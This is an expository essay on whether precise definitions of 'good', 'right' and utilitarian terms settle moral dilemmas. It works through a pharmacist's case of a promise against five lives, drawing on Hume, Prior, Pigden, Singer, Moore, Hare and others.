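# What precise definitions of "good" and "utilitarian" settle in moral dilemmas, and what they leave open

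## What does it mean to formalise a moral term?

To formalise a moral term is to give a word such as "good", "right" or "ought" an exact definition, or explicit rules of inference, so that anyone can check step by step what follows from a sentence containing it. People have long wanted such definitions. In Plato's *Republic*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* retells it, Cephalus defines justice as speaking the truth and paying one's debts. Socrates replies that if someone has borrowed a weapon from a friend who is now out of his mind, returning it would pay the debt but would be wrong. The Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally published the first logical system for "ought" only in 1926, and researchers are still formalising moral theories of all kinds. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026), for instance, presents a logic for Kant's Formula of the Universal Law, the rule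 that one should act only on principles one could will everyone to follow.

Suppose a pharmacist has five doses of a drug and has promised them all to Ana. Ana needs all five and would gain 40 years of life from them. Five other patients need one dose each and would each gain 6 years. Anyone who goes untreated dies at once.

The promise favours Ana, and so do the 40 years she would gain, since the others would gain only 30 between them. The reason to favour the others is that there are five of them. The case resembles one that the philosopher John Taurek made famous in 1977. In the version in *John Taurek, “Should the Numbers Count?”*, from the educational site Academy 4SC, one badly injured person needs a whole dose of a drug and five others need a fifth of it each. Most people would save the five. Taurek denied that anyone is obliged to, other things being equal, and suggested that he would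 flip a coin. Other things are not equal in Ana's case, so people have more to disagree about.

### Hard cases and genuine dilemmas

Ana's case is a *hard case*, meaning that people do not know, or do not agree on, what the pharmacist ought to do. In ordinary speech that is enough to make it a dilemma, but philosophers usually use a stricter definition. In a *genuine dilemma*, morality requires the agent to do each of two acts, she can do either but not both, and neither requirement overrides the other. Socrates' weapon case does not meet the last condition, because protecting people from serious harm plainly matters more than prompt repayment.

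The dilemma of Jean-Paul Sartre's student is harder to classify. His brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and he was torn between going off to fight and staying with his mother, who had no other consolation in life. Some philosophers think he only lacked information, and would have known what to do if he had known whether he would make any difference to the war. Others think the two obligations were equally strong and that no further facts would have helped. A lack of information can't explain the dilemma in Ana's case, which stipulates that the pharmacist knows exactly who will die and how many years each will lose.

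A machine can easily check part of the definition. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a study that trains language models on moral arguments, needed conflicts with no compromise available. It used a model to extract candidates from four classic books and write each one as a description of the situation, P, and two duties, D₁ and D₂. A solver then checked that P is consistent with each duty alone but not with both together. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. Ana's case would pass too, with "keep the promise" as D₁ and "save the five" as D₂. Socrates' weapon would also pass if the first duty is to return it on demand, because the solver takes both duties as given and doesn't compare their strength.

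So it remains open whether Ana's case is a genuine dilemma. The promise might outweigh the five deaths, or the other way round. If Taurek's view extends to this case, there is no duty to save the larger group, and then there is only one requirement and nothing for it to conflict with. Or the two might be equally strong and the pharmacist's real duty might be to do one or the other, which is what most people say about a rescuer who can reach only one of two drowning swimmers. If none of this is right, he does wrong whatever he does. Our own uncertainty can't decide the matter, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, not knowing which of two obligations prevails does not show that neither does. (Some philosophers argue from the logic of "ought" that no case at all could be a genuine dilemma.)

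### Kinds of definition

Someone might try to settle the matter by defining "right" as "yielding the most years of life in total". What counts as an objection depends on what kind of definition this is.

A formal definition of a moral term might be a report of how people use the word. If so, a poor fit with usage is an objection to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes grades of fit. The weakest requires that a definition have no actual counterexamples, a stronger one that it have no possible counterexamples, and the strongest that it also capture the sense of the word. On a widely held view, "Water is H₂O" has no possible counterexamples, yet "water" and "H₂O" differ in sense. Invented cases matter here because a definition with no actual counterexamples may still have possible ones. Even if no pharmacist has ever faced the case of Ana and the five,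 it counts against the definition as a report of what competent speakers mean if they would, on reflection, refuse to call it right to let the five die.

That objection doesn't apply to a stipulation, which only assigns a meaning. The encyclopedia's example is "raimex", a made-up word for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Anyone who accepts the stipulation can be certain that raimexes are rational without ever meeting one. But a stipulation must be *conservative*, meaning that it must not establish anything new about other matters, such as whether Mercury is larger than Venus. If L is the old language and L⁺ is the same language with the new word and its definition added, then every sentence of L that can be proved in L⁺ must already be provable in L.

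This limits how much a newly defined word can help the pharmacist. Let "yearmost" mean "yielding the most years of life in total". Arithmetic shows that giving Ana the doses is yearmost. But if L already contains the ordinary word "ought", adding this definition doesn't let us prove that the pharmacist ought to give Ana the doses, unless we could already prove it in L. We would need another premise linking "yearmost" to "ought", and the moral disagreement will be about that premise.

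Axioms offer another route. Here one lays down certain sentences as true and lets them fix the word through the inferences they allow. *Prohibitions in Machines Ethics* has a very small set, which starts from "right":

- An act is wrong if and only if it is not right.
- An act is obligatory if and only if it is not right not to do it.

One could equally start from "wrong" or "obligatory" and define the other two. The rules support inferences, but they don't tell the pharmacist what to do. A method Padoa described in 1900 can prove this. It shows that axioms don't fix a word's meaning by finding two interpretations that satisfy the axioms and differ only on that word. Here, treating Ana is the only right act in one interpretation, and treating the five is the only right act in the other. Both rules and all the facts about doses and years hold either way. *Philosophy, Computing, and Artificial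 Intelligence* presents utilitarianism as an attempt to define these words in terms from outside this circle of definitions. Utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of individual welfare, meaning how well each life goes for the person living it.

It can be hard to tell which kind of definition someone is giving. Hitchcock (2020) lists advocating a position as one everyday use of definitions, alongside explaining words and making vague ones precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* acknowledges that the line between a definition and a moral theory is not sharp. Some people think that morality, by definition, governs only how we treat one another, while others regard that as a substantive claim that could be false.

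The same entry separates two senses of "morality". In the descriptive sense, it is a code that some group or person actually puts forward. In the normative sense, it is the code that all rational people would put forward under specified conditions. An outsider can agree that a town's pharmacists have a code that puts promises first without concluding anything about how to behave. Accepting a normative definition, however, commits a person to regarding some conduct as immoral, which helps explain why philosophers dispute such definitions.

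### Carnap's four tests

Many attempts to make a moral word exact keep some of its ordinary meaning and change the rest. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this *explication*, the replacement of a vague word with an exact one that serves the same purpose better. In 1950 he set four requirements for an explication: similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity (quoted in Dutilh Novaes and Reck, 2015, *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*).

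Heat illustrates this. People first sort things into warm and not warm, then call one thing warmer than another, and finally measure temperature in degrees. Temperature is similar to the old notion because things we call warm generally have a higher temperature than things we call cool, though the match is loose, since a metal handle feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature. It is exact because there are rules for assigning the number. It is fruitful because physical laws can be stated in terms of temperature but not in terms of "warm". Simplicity is the least important criterion, and only decides between candidates that already do well on the other three.

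A formal definition can depart further from the ordinary concept when there is enough to gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* repeats Carnap's example of the common-sense word "fish", which once covered whales. Biologists did better with a concept that excluded them. *Methodology* also describes a step that comes before any of the tests, specifying which use of the word is at issue. The logician Alfred Tarski explicated "true" as it occurs in "true sentence", not in "true friend". In Ana's case, somebody has to say whether "right" is meant to pick out the act that the pharmacist should choose, or any act for which nobody could fairly blame him. These two meanings may well pick out different acts.

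"Yielding the most years of life" is an exact and simple explication of "right", but anyone who thinks that a promise counts for something in itself will find it not very similar to the ordinary meaning. Its fruitfulness is harder to judge, since temperature proved fruitful by appearing in physical laws and it isn't obvious what would play that part for a moral word. Carnap did not think a term had one correct explication, and he accepted several for different purposes. Critics of the method include Peter Strawson, who objected that it changes the subject.

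### Four meanings of "trivial"

Suppose people adopt the definition anyway. Whether this makes moral conclusions trivial, so that only the definitions are hard, depends on what "trivial" means, and it can mean at least four things.

Formalising a moral term may mean that the *verdict*, the statement that a particular act is right, wrong, permitted or required, follows in a few steps. In the pharmacy example, 5 times 6 is 30, which is less than 40, so giving Ana the doses is right. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) gives an example without arithmetic. It encodes Kant's universal law test in Isabelle, a program for constructing and checking proofs, and adds definitions of lies and jokes. The system then shows that jokes are permissible and lies are not. Much of the philosophy was already in the definitions and in the universal law, which is an axiom of the system.

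A statement can also be trivial because it is true by definition and gives no information about the world. "Raimexes are rational" is trivial in this way, and so, under the proposed definition, is "the act that yields the most years is right". The verdict on Ana is not, because it depends on the facts. If each of the five stood to gain 9 years instead of 6, their total would be 45 and the verdict would flip. A conclusion can follow quickly from a definition and still be informative, though I suspect people often assume otherwise.

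In other systems, the moral symbol adds nothing. Mally's is the classic example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mally's Deontic Logic* shows that it implies that every truth ought to be the case. Mally wrote !A for "A ought to be the case". His first axiom says that whatever follows from something that ought to be the case also ought to be the case. He used the material conditional, on which "if B then A" is true whenever A is true. Another axiom guarantees that there is some B that ought to be the case. If A is any truth, "if B then A" holds, so by the first axiom A ought to be the case.

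The converse takes one more axiom, which says that the unconditionally obligatory does not require its own negation. Suppose that A ought to be the case and is not. Since A is false, "if A then anything" is true, including "if A then the negation of what is unconditionally obligatory". By the first axiom that negation ought to be the case too, which the extra axiom rules out. Putting the two halves together gives

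A ↔ !A

so that if the pharmacist treats Ana, that is what ought to happen, and if he treats the five, that is what ought to happen. Karl Menger, who published the result in 1939, called the sign "superfluous", because one can insert it or cancel it anywhere.

In Mally's system, the moral term can be removed from any sentence without putting anything in its place. An ordinary definition requires a replacement. If "right" means "yielding the most years", a sentence that drops "right" has to make a claim about years instead. Fairly modest changes to Mally's axioms produce something close to modern *deontic logic*, the logic of "ought", "permitted" and "forbidden", in which the collapse does not occur.

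Last, "trivial" may mean that the answer is easy to find, which is separate from whether the premises settle it. Mally looked for strange consequences of his five axioms and remarked on thirteen theorems that surprised him, but A ↔ !A does not appear in his book. Similarly, *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) reports that automated theorem provers helped to reveal hidden issues in the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument for a basic principle of morality. Ana's case is easy because the story supplies the 40 and the 6. A pharmacist with real patients would have to estimate those numbers, and an exact definition of "right" would not help with that.

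## How does a definition turn facts into a moral verdict?

The pharmacist in Ana's case knows how many doses he has, how many years each patient would gain and what he promised, but he can't deduce from these facts alone what he ought to do. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality reason for a while about God or human affairs, using "is" and "is not", and then switch without warning to "ought" and "ought not". He wanted a reason for the switch, because it seemed inconceivable to him that "ought" statements could follow from "is" statements. People usually shorten his point to "no ought from is".

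It rests on the idea that the conclusion of a valid argument contains nothing that was not already in its premises. In *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, Pigden (1989) gives the example that "God commands that I do X" does not entail "I ought to do X". One has to add a premise such as "I ought to do whatever God commands", which already contains an "ought". A premise that links a statement of fact to a moral verdict in this way is a *bridge premise*.

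### Prior's counterexamples

The New Zealand logician Arthur Prior defended Hume's point in 1949 and attacked it in 1960. Pigden's 2025 review of *Barriers to Entailment*, a book by the logician Gillian Russell, sets out the attack as a dilemma. The argument starts from the premise that tea-drinking is common in England. Since "A or B" is true whenever A is true, it follows that either tea-drinking is common there or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. If that conclusion is a moral statement, Prior has derived an "ought" from an "is". If it isn't, he can combine it with another non-moral premise, that tea-drinking is *not* common in England, and derive that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, which is certainly a moral statement.

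A pharmacist could not use this inference to decide whom to treat. "He has five doses" entails both "either he has five doses or he ought to treat Ana" and "either he has five doses or he ought to treat the five". J. M. Shorter remarked in 1961 that Prior's examples have "a certain futility", because they are useless to anyone deciding what to do.

Pigden answered Prior with a general theorem of logic. If a word appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in the premises, one can replace it throughout the conclusion with any other word of the same grammatical type, and the argument will still be valid. This is because an argument is valid when no reinterpretation of its non-logical words makes the premises true and the conclusion false. If "ought" does not occur in the premises, reinterpreting it can't affect their truth, so if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true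 whatever "ought" means. In another of Prior's examples, undertakers are church officers, so if church officers ought to be reverent, undertakers ought to be reverent. Pigden replaces "ought to be reverent" with "are hedgehogs", and the argument is still valid.

Pigden also uses the hedgehog example to argue that Hume's gap doesn't support the view that moral statements are neither true nor false. Nobody can derive an informative conclusion about hedgehogs from premises that don't mention them, yet nobody infers from this that statements about hedgehogs are neither true nor false.

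His proof treats "ought" as ordinary vocabulary, whereas deontic logicians usually treat it as a logical word with fixed rules. In *How to Prove Hume's Law*, Russell proves a version that allows "ought" to be a logical word. She classes a sentence as normative if it can change from true to false when one changes only which possible worlds count as ideal. Purely descriptive premises stay true through any such change, so they don't entail a conclusion that the change can make false. The exception is a conclusion that no such change could make false once the premises are true, such as Prior's statement about tea and New Zealanders.

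Mavrodes put forward a more useful inference in 1964, which falls under the same exception. If "ought" implies "can", then the fact that the pharmacist cannot save all six patients means he has no duty to. This rules out only a duty he couldn't have fulfilled anyway, and he still has to choose between Ana and the five.

John Searle, in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (1964), tried to get further by starting from a promise. Jones says, "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars." Searle infers, in turn, that Jones has promised, that he has placed himself under an obligation, that he is under an obligation, and that he ought to pay. Applied to a promise by the pharmacist to give Ana the doses, the same steps seem to prove that Ana should get the drug. But the steps need linking premises, for example that to promise is to place oneself under an obligation. Searle regarded these as tautologies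 or facts about the use of words, not as moral principles. Even if he was right, the argument only establishes what someone ought to do other things being equal, and they are probably not equal here, because five other people's lives are at stake.

Hume himself used a definition to get from facts to moral verdicts. Pigden's *On the Triviality of Hume's Law* points out that he defined virtue as whatever mental quality gives a spectator a pleasing sentiment of approbation, and then set out to discover, as a matter of fact, which qualities have that effect. Pigden reads Hume as denying only that logic alone can derive moral verdicts from facts. Other readers think Hume also meant to rule out deriving them with the help of definitions, but that is hard to reconcile with his own use of one.

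### Three definitions for Ana's case

The pharmacist can get a verdict at once by using a definition of "right" as the bridge premise, but different definitions give different verdicts.

| Definition | Facts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| An act is right if and only if no available act yields more years of life in total. | Treating Ana yields 40 years. Treating the five yields 5 × 6 = 30. | Treating Ana is right. |
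| An act is right if and only if no available act saves more people. | Treating Ana saves one person. Treating the five saves five. | Treating the five is right. |
| An act is right if and only if it breaks none of the agent's promises. | The pharmacist promised Ana all five doses. Treating the five breaks that promise. | Treating Ana is right. |

Three pharmacists who each adopted one of these definitions could agree on everything in the middle column and find no fault in one another's reasoning. Someone who thinks the number of people matters most can still see that 40 is more than 30, and that the verdict for Ana follows if "right" is defined as in the first row. The pharmacists disagree only about the definitions in the left-hand column, and further facts about doses, years or promises need not settle that disagreement.

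Two of the definitions favour Ana only because of the details of the story. Raising the five's gain to 9 years each would, as before, reverse the verdict in the first row, but it would not change the other two. If Ana released the pharmacist from his promise, only the verdict in the last row would change. Either act would then be right, since neither would break a promise.

Many people would reject all three definitions because they think years, numbers and promises all matter. They would need a definition with a rule for weighing a promise against a death. Writing that rule is at least as hard as deciding what to do about Ana.

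Pigden argues that a definition of a moral word in non-moral terms fails whether it is offered as a report or as a stipulation. As a report of what "right" means in English, he thinks it is false, for a reason that goes back to G. E. Moore, so the argument for the verdict is valid but has a false premise. As a stipulation it is harmless, but then "treating Ana is right" means no more than "treating Ana is yearmost". A person can avoid both problems by offering the definition as a moral principle. The verdict is then a real moral verdict, but opponents can raise moral objections to the principle, and its defender has to answer them.

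### Principles that go round in a circle

Some sentences seem to belong in the left-hand column, but no verdict follows from them. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called them "sham-axioms" in *The Methods of Ethics*. They seem certain because they amount to the claim that it is right to do what it is right to do.

One of his examples is "It is right to act rationally". This only seems informative, because "acting rationally" is another phrase for doing what we see to be right. Another is that the lower parts of our nature should obey the higher part. The higher part is reason, so this is the same principle applied to cases where some impulse resists. Sidgwick found a similar problem in the principle of justice, that we ought to give every man his own, because "his own" could only mean what it is right that he should have. In the pharmacy, Ana's friends might say that the doses are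 hers because the pharmacist promised them to her, and the friends of the five might say that a life-saving drug belongs to whoever can be saved with the least of it. Both sides could accept the principle of justice without changing their positions.

Circular reasoning can be harder to notice in a longer argument. The Stoics held that the ultimate end is to live according to nature, and that reason naturally governs human beings. But one answer to what reason requires is to live according to nature, which is where the argument began. Joseph Butler, the eighteenth-century bishop and moralist, argued that it is reasonable to live according to nature, that conscience is naturally supreme in us, and that it is therefore reasonable to obey conscience. He also held that the true rules of morality are reasonable in themselves. Sidgwick objected that if conscience is just reason applied to conduct,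 Butler's argument amounts to saying that it is reasonable to live naturally and natural to live reasonably. Sidgwick thought that almost all the general statements about virtue in Greek ethics could be called tautologies unless one read them as statements of the problem. Aristotle's remark that good conduct lies somewhere between different kinds of bad conduct indicates roughly where to look for it but gives no method for finding it.

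The first definition makes "the act that yields the most years is right" true by definition, but someone with no opinion about what is right can still apply it by counting years. Nobody can work out what is "his own", in the sense Sidgwick identified, without first deciding what it is right for each person to have.

Sidgwick still looked for self-evident principles "of real significance", and he kept axioms of prudence, justice and rational benevolence. His axiom of justice is that similar cases ought to be treated similarly. Unlike "give every man his own", it isn't a sham, but it can't settle Ana's case until somebody decides which differences between her and the five matter. Like each of them, she will die without the drug, but she differs in the doses she needs, the years she would gain and the promise she has received.

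### Singer's argument that the definition is the trivial part

The pharmacists disagree only about the definition, but the philosopher Peter Singer argued in *The Triviality Of The Debate Over "Is-Ought" And The Definition Of "Moral"* (1973) that the kind of definition we choose makes no practical difference. He accepted that some definitions of morality allow us to move from facts to moral judgements and that others don't.

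Singer began with two extreme views. The first, which he called *neutralism*, holds that a person's moral principles are whichever principles they allow to override their others, whatever the content or form. "Clasp your hands three times every hour" could be a moral principle, and so could "Everyone ought to do what is in my interest". People sometimes talk this way, as when they say that art was someone's morality. The opposite view, *descriptivism*, holds that a principle must meet conditions of form and content to count as moral. In Singer's example of this view, moral judgements must concern suffering and happiness, impartially assessed.

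Jack wants Bill to give money to famine relief instead of buying a Mercedes when a cheaper Morris would do. If neutralism is true, Bill's moral principles are by definition the ones he puts first, so if Jack can show that giving accords with them, Bill will give, provided he acts rationally. But Jack can't show this by citing facts about the famine, because Bill can reply that, on his moral principles, suffering matters only when he, his family or his friends experience it. Jack can't object that Bill would reject this principle if he himself were starving, because neutralists don't require a moral principle to pass such a test.

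Under descriptivism, Jack can prove by definition that Bill morally ought to give the money to famine relief, because it would do more there to reduce suffering and increase happiness. Bill can accept every step of the proof and still say that, if that is what morality is about, he isn't interested in it.

Singer then considered a middle view, which he attributed to the philosopher R. M. Hare. On this view, a moral principle can have any content, but anyone who accepts it is committed to acting on it. The principle must also be *universalisable*, which roughly means that the person accepting it is prepared to apply it to everyone, including themselves in other people's positions. Jack can then ask Bill how he would feel if he were starving while others bought luxuries. If Bill can't accept that, he can't defend the Mercedes on moral grounds. Hare therefore seems to have linked both facts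 to morality and morality to action.

Singer found two ways Bill could avoid the verdict. Bill might hold an ideal of standing on one's own two feet, and be willing to starve for it. Few people would, but it is logically possible. Or Bill might be an egoist who puts first a principle that he would not universalise. On this definition, he then has no moral principles, so he can buy the car without violating any. The middle view links morality to action better than descriptivism does only for people who universalise their principles but care more about some ideal than about suffering, and these people don't mind being asked how they would like to be treated that way themselves.

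Singer concluded that every definition leaves a gap between facts and action. A neutralist places it between the facts and the moral judgement, while a descriptivist places it between the moral judgement and the act. To persuade Bill to act, Jack would have to appeal to much the same things in either case, such as Bill's sympathy for others, the fulfilment he might find in helping them, and the futility of a life spent on selfish concerns. A descriptivist would call these reasons for being moral, and a neutralist would call them reasons for changing one's moral principles.

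The pharmacist can give the same reply as Bill. If his colleagues persuade him that "right" means "saving the most people", he can agree that treating the five is right, add that he is a man who keeps his promises, and still give the doses to Ana.

Singer called the choice of definition trivial, meaning that nothing of practical significance depends on it. People who say that exact definitions make moral verdicts trivial usually mean that a verdict follows from the definition and the facts in a few steps. Both claims can be true. If Bill accepts the descriptivist definition, Jack can reach his verdict in one step, but Bill still has to decide which car to buy.

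They conflict if someone adds that the definition is the hard part. Whether it is depends on what a person is deciding when he adopts one. If the pharmacist is only deciding how to use a word, Singer is right that little depends on it. If he adopts "right means yielding the most years" and intends to do whatever is right, he has decided to let five people die. He could have made that hard decision without defining anything.

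Singer thought that clarity had some value. He warned against arguments that change the definition of "moral" partway through. Someone might first argue that moral principles must by definition be about suffering and happiness, and then that anyone with coherent principles must act on moral ones, since moral principles are by definition overriding. He wanted philosophers to sort this out in the introduction to a book and then move on to the rest of it.

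### Blame, law and public argument

Singer asks what reasons Bill has when deciding what to do with his own money. But people also use moral words to judge one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a definition on which a negative judgement of an act is moral only if it involves the idea that there is a prima facie case for punishing the act. If people use "wrong" in that sense, then whether the pharmacist acted wrongly affects how they may treat him, even if he has no interest in morality.

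The encyclopedia also notes that people often evaluate and change laws on moral grounds, and a law may contain a moral word. For example, a law might require a town's licensing board to suspend any pharmacist who allocates drugs wrongly. If the board defines "wrongly" by years of life lost, the pharmacist can treat Ana and keep his licence, but if it defines the word by the number of people saved, he will lose his licence for treating her. So the board's choice of definition can give him a new reason to treat the five.

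Singer could reply that the consequences come from the rule about suspension, not from the definition. A town that changed its definition of "wrong" could also change the rule, and the arguments about whom to suspend would stay the same. This seems correct for a town writing its rules from scratch. But towns don't rewrite all their rules whenever people start to use a word differently, and while the old wording is in force, the board's interpretation of it matters a good deal to the pharmacist.

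In public argument, too, a shared definition may matter more than Singer allowed. He granted that if moral principles must be universalisable, Bill cannot dismiss Jack's question as irrelevant while claiming to act on moral principles. If Bill were a neutralist, he could dismiss it. Singer replied that Bill is free to drop the claim, and logically he is. But someone who depends on his neighbours' trust may not want to tell them he has no moral principles. Singer offered no evidence about how many people would give up the Mercedes rather than say that.

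Singer later demanded that we act morally, but he didn't claim to give everyone a reason to do so. Sugimoto's *Peter Singer and the “Why be Moral?” Problem* examines this apparent contradiction. It is less serious if the demand is aimed mainly at people who already want to be moral, since they can't dismiss it as Bill does.

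## Why is "good" so hard to define?

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore (1903) argued in *Principia Ethica* that "good" has no definition in the sense that matters to ethics. In the book's first chapter, *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, he allowed that people could stipulate a meaning for the word or report how English speakers use it. But he thought nobody could define it by describing what goodness consists of, as one might define a horse by its legs, head, heart, liver and other parts and how they are arranged, because goodness is simple and has no parts. He compared it to the colour yellow. A physicist can describe the light that makes people see yellow, but the description won't tell someone who has never seen the colour what it is.

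Moore did think that people could define *the good*, by which he meant everything that is good. Pleasure might turn out to be the only thing that is good. That would be a discovery about which things have the quality of goodness, like discovering which fruits are yellow. He objected only to settling the matter by claiming that "good" means "pleasant".

### The open question argument

In his main argument, Moore tests any proposed definition of "good" in the same way. N stands for the proposed meaning, such as "pleasant" or, in one of his examples, "what we desire to desire".

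1. If "good" means N, then to ask whether something that is N is good is only to ask whether something that is N is N.
2. Nobody who understood the words could seriously wonder about that, any more than they could wonder whether a bachelor is unmarried.
3. But people who understand the words can seriously wonder whether something that is N is good.
4. So "good" does not mean N.

Suppose we desire to desire knowledge. We can still ask whether it is good that we do, and this seems to be the same sort of question as whether knowledge itself is good, not the much more convoluted question of whether we desire to desire to desire to desire knowledge. In the pharmacy, it also makes sense to ask, "Treating Ana yields the most years of life, but is it good?" Moore supported the third step only with examples like these, so he had no proof that every future definition would fail.

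Moore also described an argument between two people, one who defines "good" as "pleasant" and another who defines it as "desired". The second may prove that people often desire things other than pleasure, but that is only psychology and doesn't show that the first is wrong about what is good. Moore compared them to two people arguing about triangles, one who defines a triangle as a circle and another who defines it as a straight line. Each can prove that circles are not straight lines, but this doesn't refute the other's definition. If they are only arguing about how most people use the word "good", nothing follows about how anyone should act.

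Moore took his example of the mistake from Sidgwick's discussion of Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism. Sidgwick noticed that Bentham called the greatest happiness of everyone concerned the right end of human action, but elsewhere seemed to use "right" to mean "conducive to the general happiness". With that definition, Bentham's principle amounts only to the claim that the greatest happiness is conducive to the general happiness. Moore thought the principle might still be true, but that Bentham would need a reason for it other than the meaning of "right".

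In *The Naturalistic Fallacy*, a chapter published in 1949, Prior concluded that Moore's argument works only against people who present "nothing but pleasure is good" as an important discovery and then, when someone disagrees, reply that this is what "good" means. Prior pointed out that if this definition makes their opponents contradict themselves, it also makes their own claim a truism. A consistent *naturalist*, who identifies goodness with a natural property such as pleasantness, can admit that "what is pleasant is good" is trivial when he says it. Prior thought he should also be willing to call his subject "Hedonics" instead of ethics.

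Defining "good" as "conducive to survival" makes only one principle trivial, namely that whatever is conducive to survival is good. But as Prior observed, that is the principle the definition was meant to prove.

### Did Moore assume his conclusion?

In 1939 the American philosopher William Frankena objected that Moore had assumed what he set out to prove. *The Naturalistic Fallacy and the History of Metaethics* (Sinclair, 2019) explains how the objection applies to the open question argument. If a question counts as open when the meanings of its words don't settle it, someone who believes that "good" means "pleasant" will deny that "it is pleasant, but is it good?" is open. So the argument's third step will persuade only those who have already rejected the definition.

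Moore's defenders could say instead that a question is open when people can't settle it just by reflecting on what they understand by the words. The third step then looks plausible, but the second faces the *paradox of analysis*. If a definition is correct, its two sides mean the same, so it seems that anyone who understands both should see at once that it is correct and learn nothing from it. Yet people do learn from definitions. A child who can pick out circles may have to think before agreeing that a circle consists of all the points on a flat surface at a certain distance from a centre. "Good" might also have a correct definition that people would wonder about for a time because it isn't obvious.

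The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* compares this to grammar. English speakers say "a big red bus" and not "a red big bus", but many would hesitate if someone told them the rule about size and colour that they were following. Competent users of "good" might also be following a rule they wouldn't recognise. Moore's defenders can reply that the comparison soon breaks down, because people who agree about everything else seem able to disagree much more about morality than about grammar.

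Another version of the argument avoids Frankena's charge. It starts from the premise that these questions *seem* open to competent speakers, which a naturalist can accept, and adds that the best explanation is that they are open. This makes the argument weaker, because there are other explanations. Prior suggested, on the naturalist's behalf, that the questions seem open because people use "good" to mean several things, including that something is pleasant, customary, desired or helpful for survival. If someone proposes that it means "promotes survival", we still have the other meanings in mind, so we hear "but is it good?" as "but do we desire it?" Sinclair notes that defenders of this sort of argument concede that it creates only a presumption against defining "good".

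### Water and Moral Twin Earth

Other naturalists accept that "good" has no definition in natural terms and deny that this matters. Before modern chemistry, someone who understood the word "water" could still have asked whether water was H₂O. Chemists discovered that it is, even though the two terms differ in sense. On one theory, "water" refers to H₂O because H₂O is the stuff in lakes and rivers that caused people to use the word as they do. "Good" might similarly refer to whatever natural property regulates our use of it. Identifying that property would take investigation as well as reflection on the word's meaning.

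The philosophers Horgan and Timmons argued that this theory makes moral truth relative. They adapted a thought experiment about a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes is a different chemical, XYZ. People there call it "water", but their word refers to XYZ. If a visitor from Earth says "that isn't water" and a local says "yes, it is", both are right, and once they know the chemistry they have nothing left to argue about.

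*A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* presents a version of the thought experiment in which people on Earth apply "good" to whatever maximises net happiness, while people on Moral Twin Earth apply it to acts they can will as a universal law. People on Moral Twin Earth disregard options that fail this test and resent anyone who chooses them. The word guides choices and feelings in the same way on both planets, but different properties regulate its use.

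A pharmacist on each planet faces Ana's case, except that the five now stand to gain 9 years each. The one on Earth says it would be good to treat the five, because together they would gain more years of happy life than Ana. The one on Moral Twin Earth thinks nobody could will a law allowing pharmacists to break such promises, and says it would not be good. If "good" works like "water", both are right and they don't disagree. Horgan and Timmons think the pharmacists clearly do disagree, and conclude that "good" means the same on both planets.

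Some naturalists question that intuition. *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) argues that the example leaves out details and stops being convincing once they are supplied. It also suggests that naturalists could treat the last "ought" before action, unlike other moral judgements, as an expression of attitude. The two pharmacists could then both be right about what is morally good and still disagree about what to do.

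### Hare on what "good" does

R. M. Hare, whose view of moral principles Singer discussed, had a simpler explanation of such disagreements. He held that people always use "good" to commend things, and that only the criteria vary. Sharpness is a criterion for a good knife but not for a good mattress, so someone can learn what makes a knife good without learning what makes a mattress good. But if a friend calls an unfamiliar tool good, we can tell right away that the friend is recommending it.

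On this account, the pharmacists on the two planets disagree because one commends an act and the other refuses to. The account also explains why Moore's questions seem open. Describing an act, however fully, does not commend it, so it still makes sense to ask whether the act is good. Hare could agree with Moore that "good" has no definition in natural terms without believing in a mysterious property of goodness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the open question argument was at least as useful to philosophers who deny that moral words refer to properties as it was to Moore's followers. The argument's most influential modern defences also appeal to the practical role of ethical concepts in deliberation, according to *Open question argument* (McPherson, 2015).

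People sometimes call an act morally good without seeming to recommend it, which is a difficulty for Hare. In Singer's example, Bill might agree that giving to famine relief is good and still buy a Mercedes without feeling guilty. Hare could say that Bill is only reporting what other people commend, but Bill may insist that he himself thinks giving is good.

Julius Kovesi (2004), in *Moral Notions*, first published in 1967, thought philosophers had paid too much attention to "good", which is not a typical evaluative word because it is the most general word of commendation. "Murder" is more typical. Kovesi took it to mean intentionally killing an innocent person for personal gain or satisfaction. People can murder in many different ways, but nobody could adopt new criteria that made gardening murder. Even if the criteria for "good" can vary as freely as Hare thought, the criteria for many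 other moral words can't.

### Jackson's network of definitions

The philosopher Frank Jackson proposed defining all the moral words together, by their places in "mature folk morality", which is what ordinary moral opinion would become if people tidied it up and made it systematic. *Moral Kombat*, by Elliott and Isserow, attributes the method to Frank Ramsey and David Lewis. Philosophers had already used it to define "belief" as whatever plays the part that our everyday theory of the mind gives to beliefs.

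To see how it works, suppose that mature opinion about "wrong" and "blameworthy" came to just four statements:

- Breaking a promise merely for convenience is wrong.
- Letting a stranger die when one could easily save her is wrong.
- Anyone who knowingly and freely does something wrong is blameworthy.
- People tend to resent those who are blameworthy.

We first replace the moral words "wrong" and "blameworthy" with variables. This gives the claim that there are properties X and Y such that breaking a promise merely for convenience has X, letting a stranger die when one could easily save her has X, anyone who knowingly and freely does something that has X has Y, and people tend to resent those who have Y. "Wrong" then refers to whatever property best fits the description of X, and "blameworthy" to whatever best fits Y. The list we started from used each word to explain the other, but these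 definitions aren't circular because the descriptions of X and Y contain no moral words.

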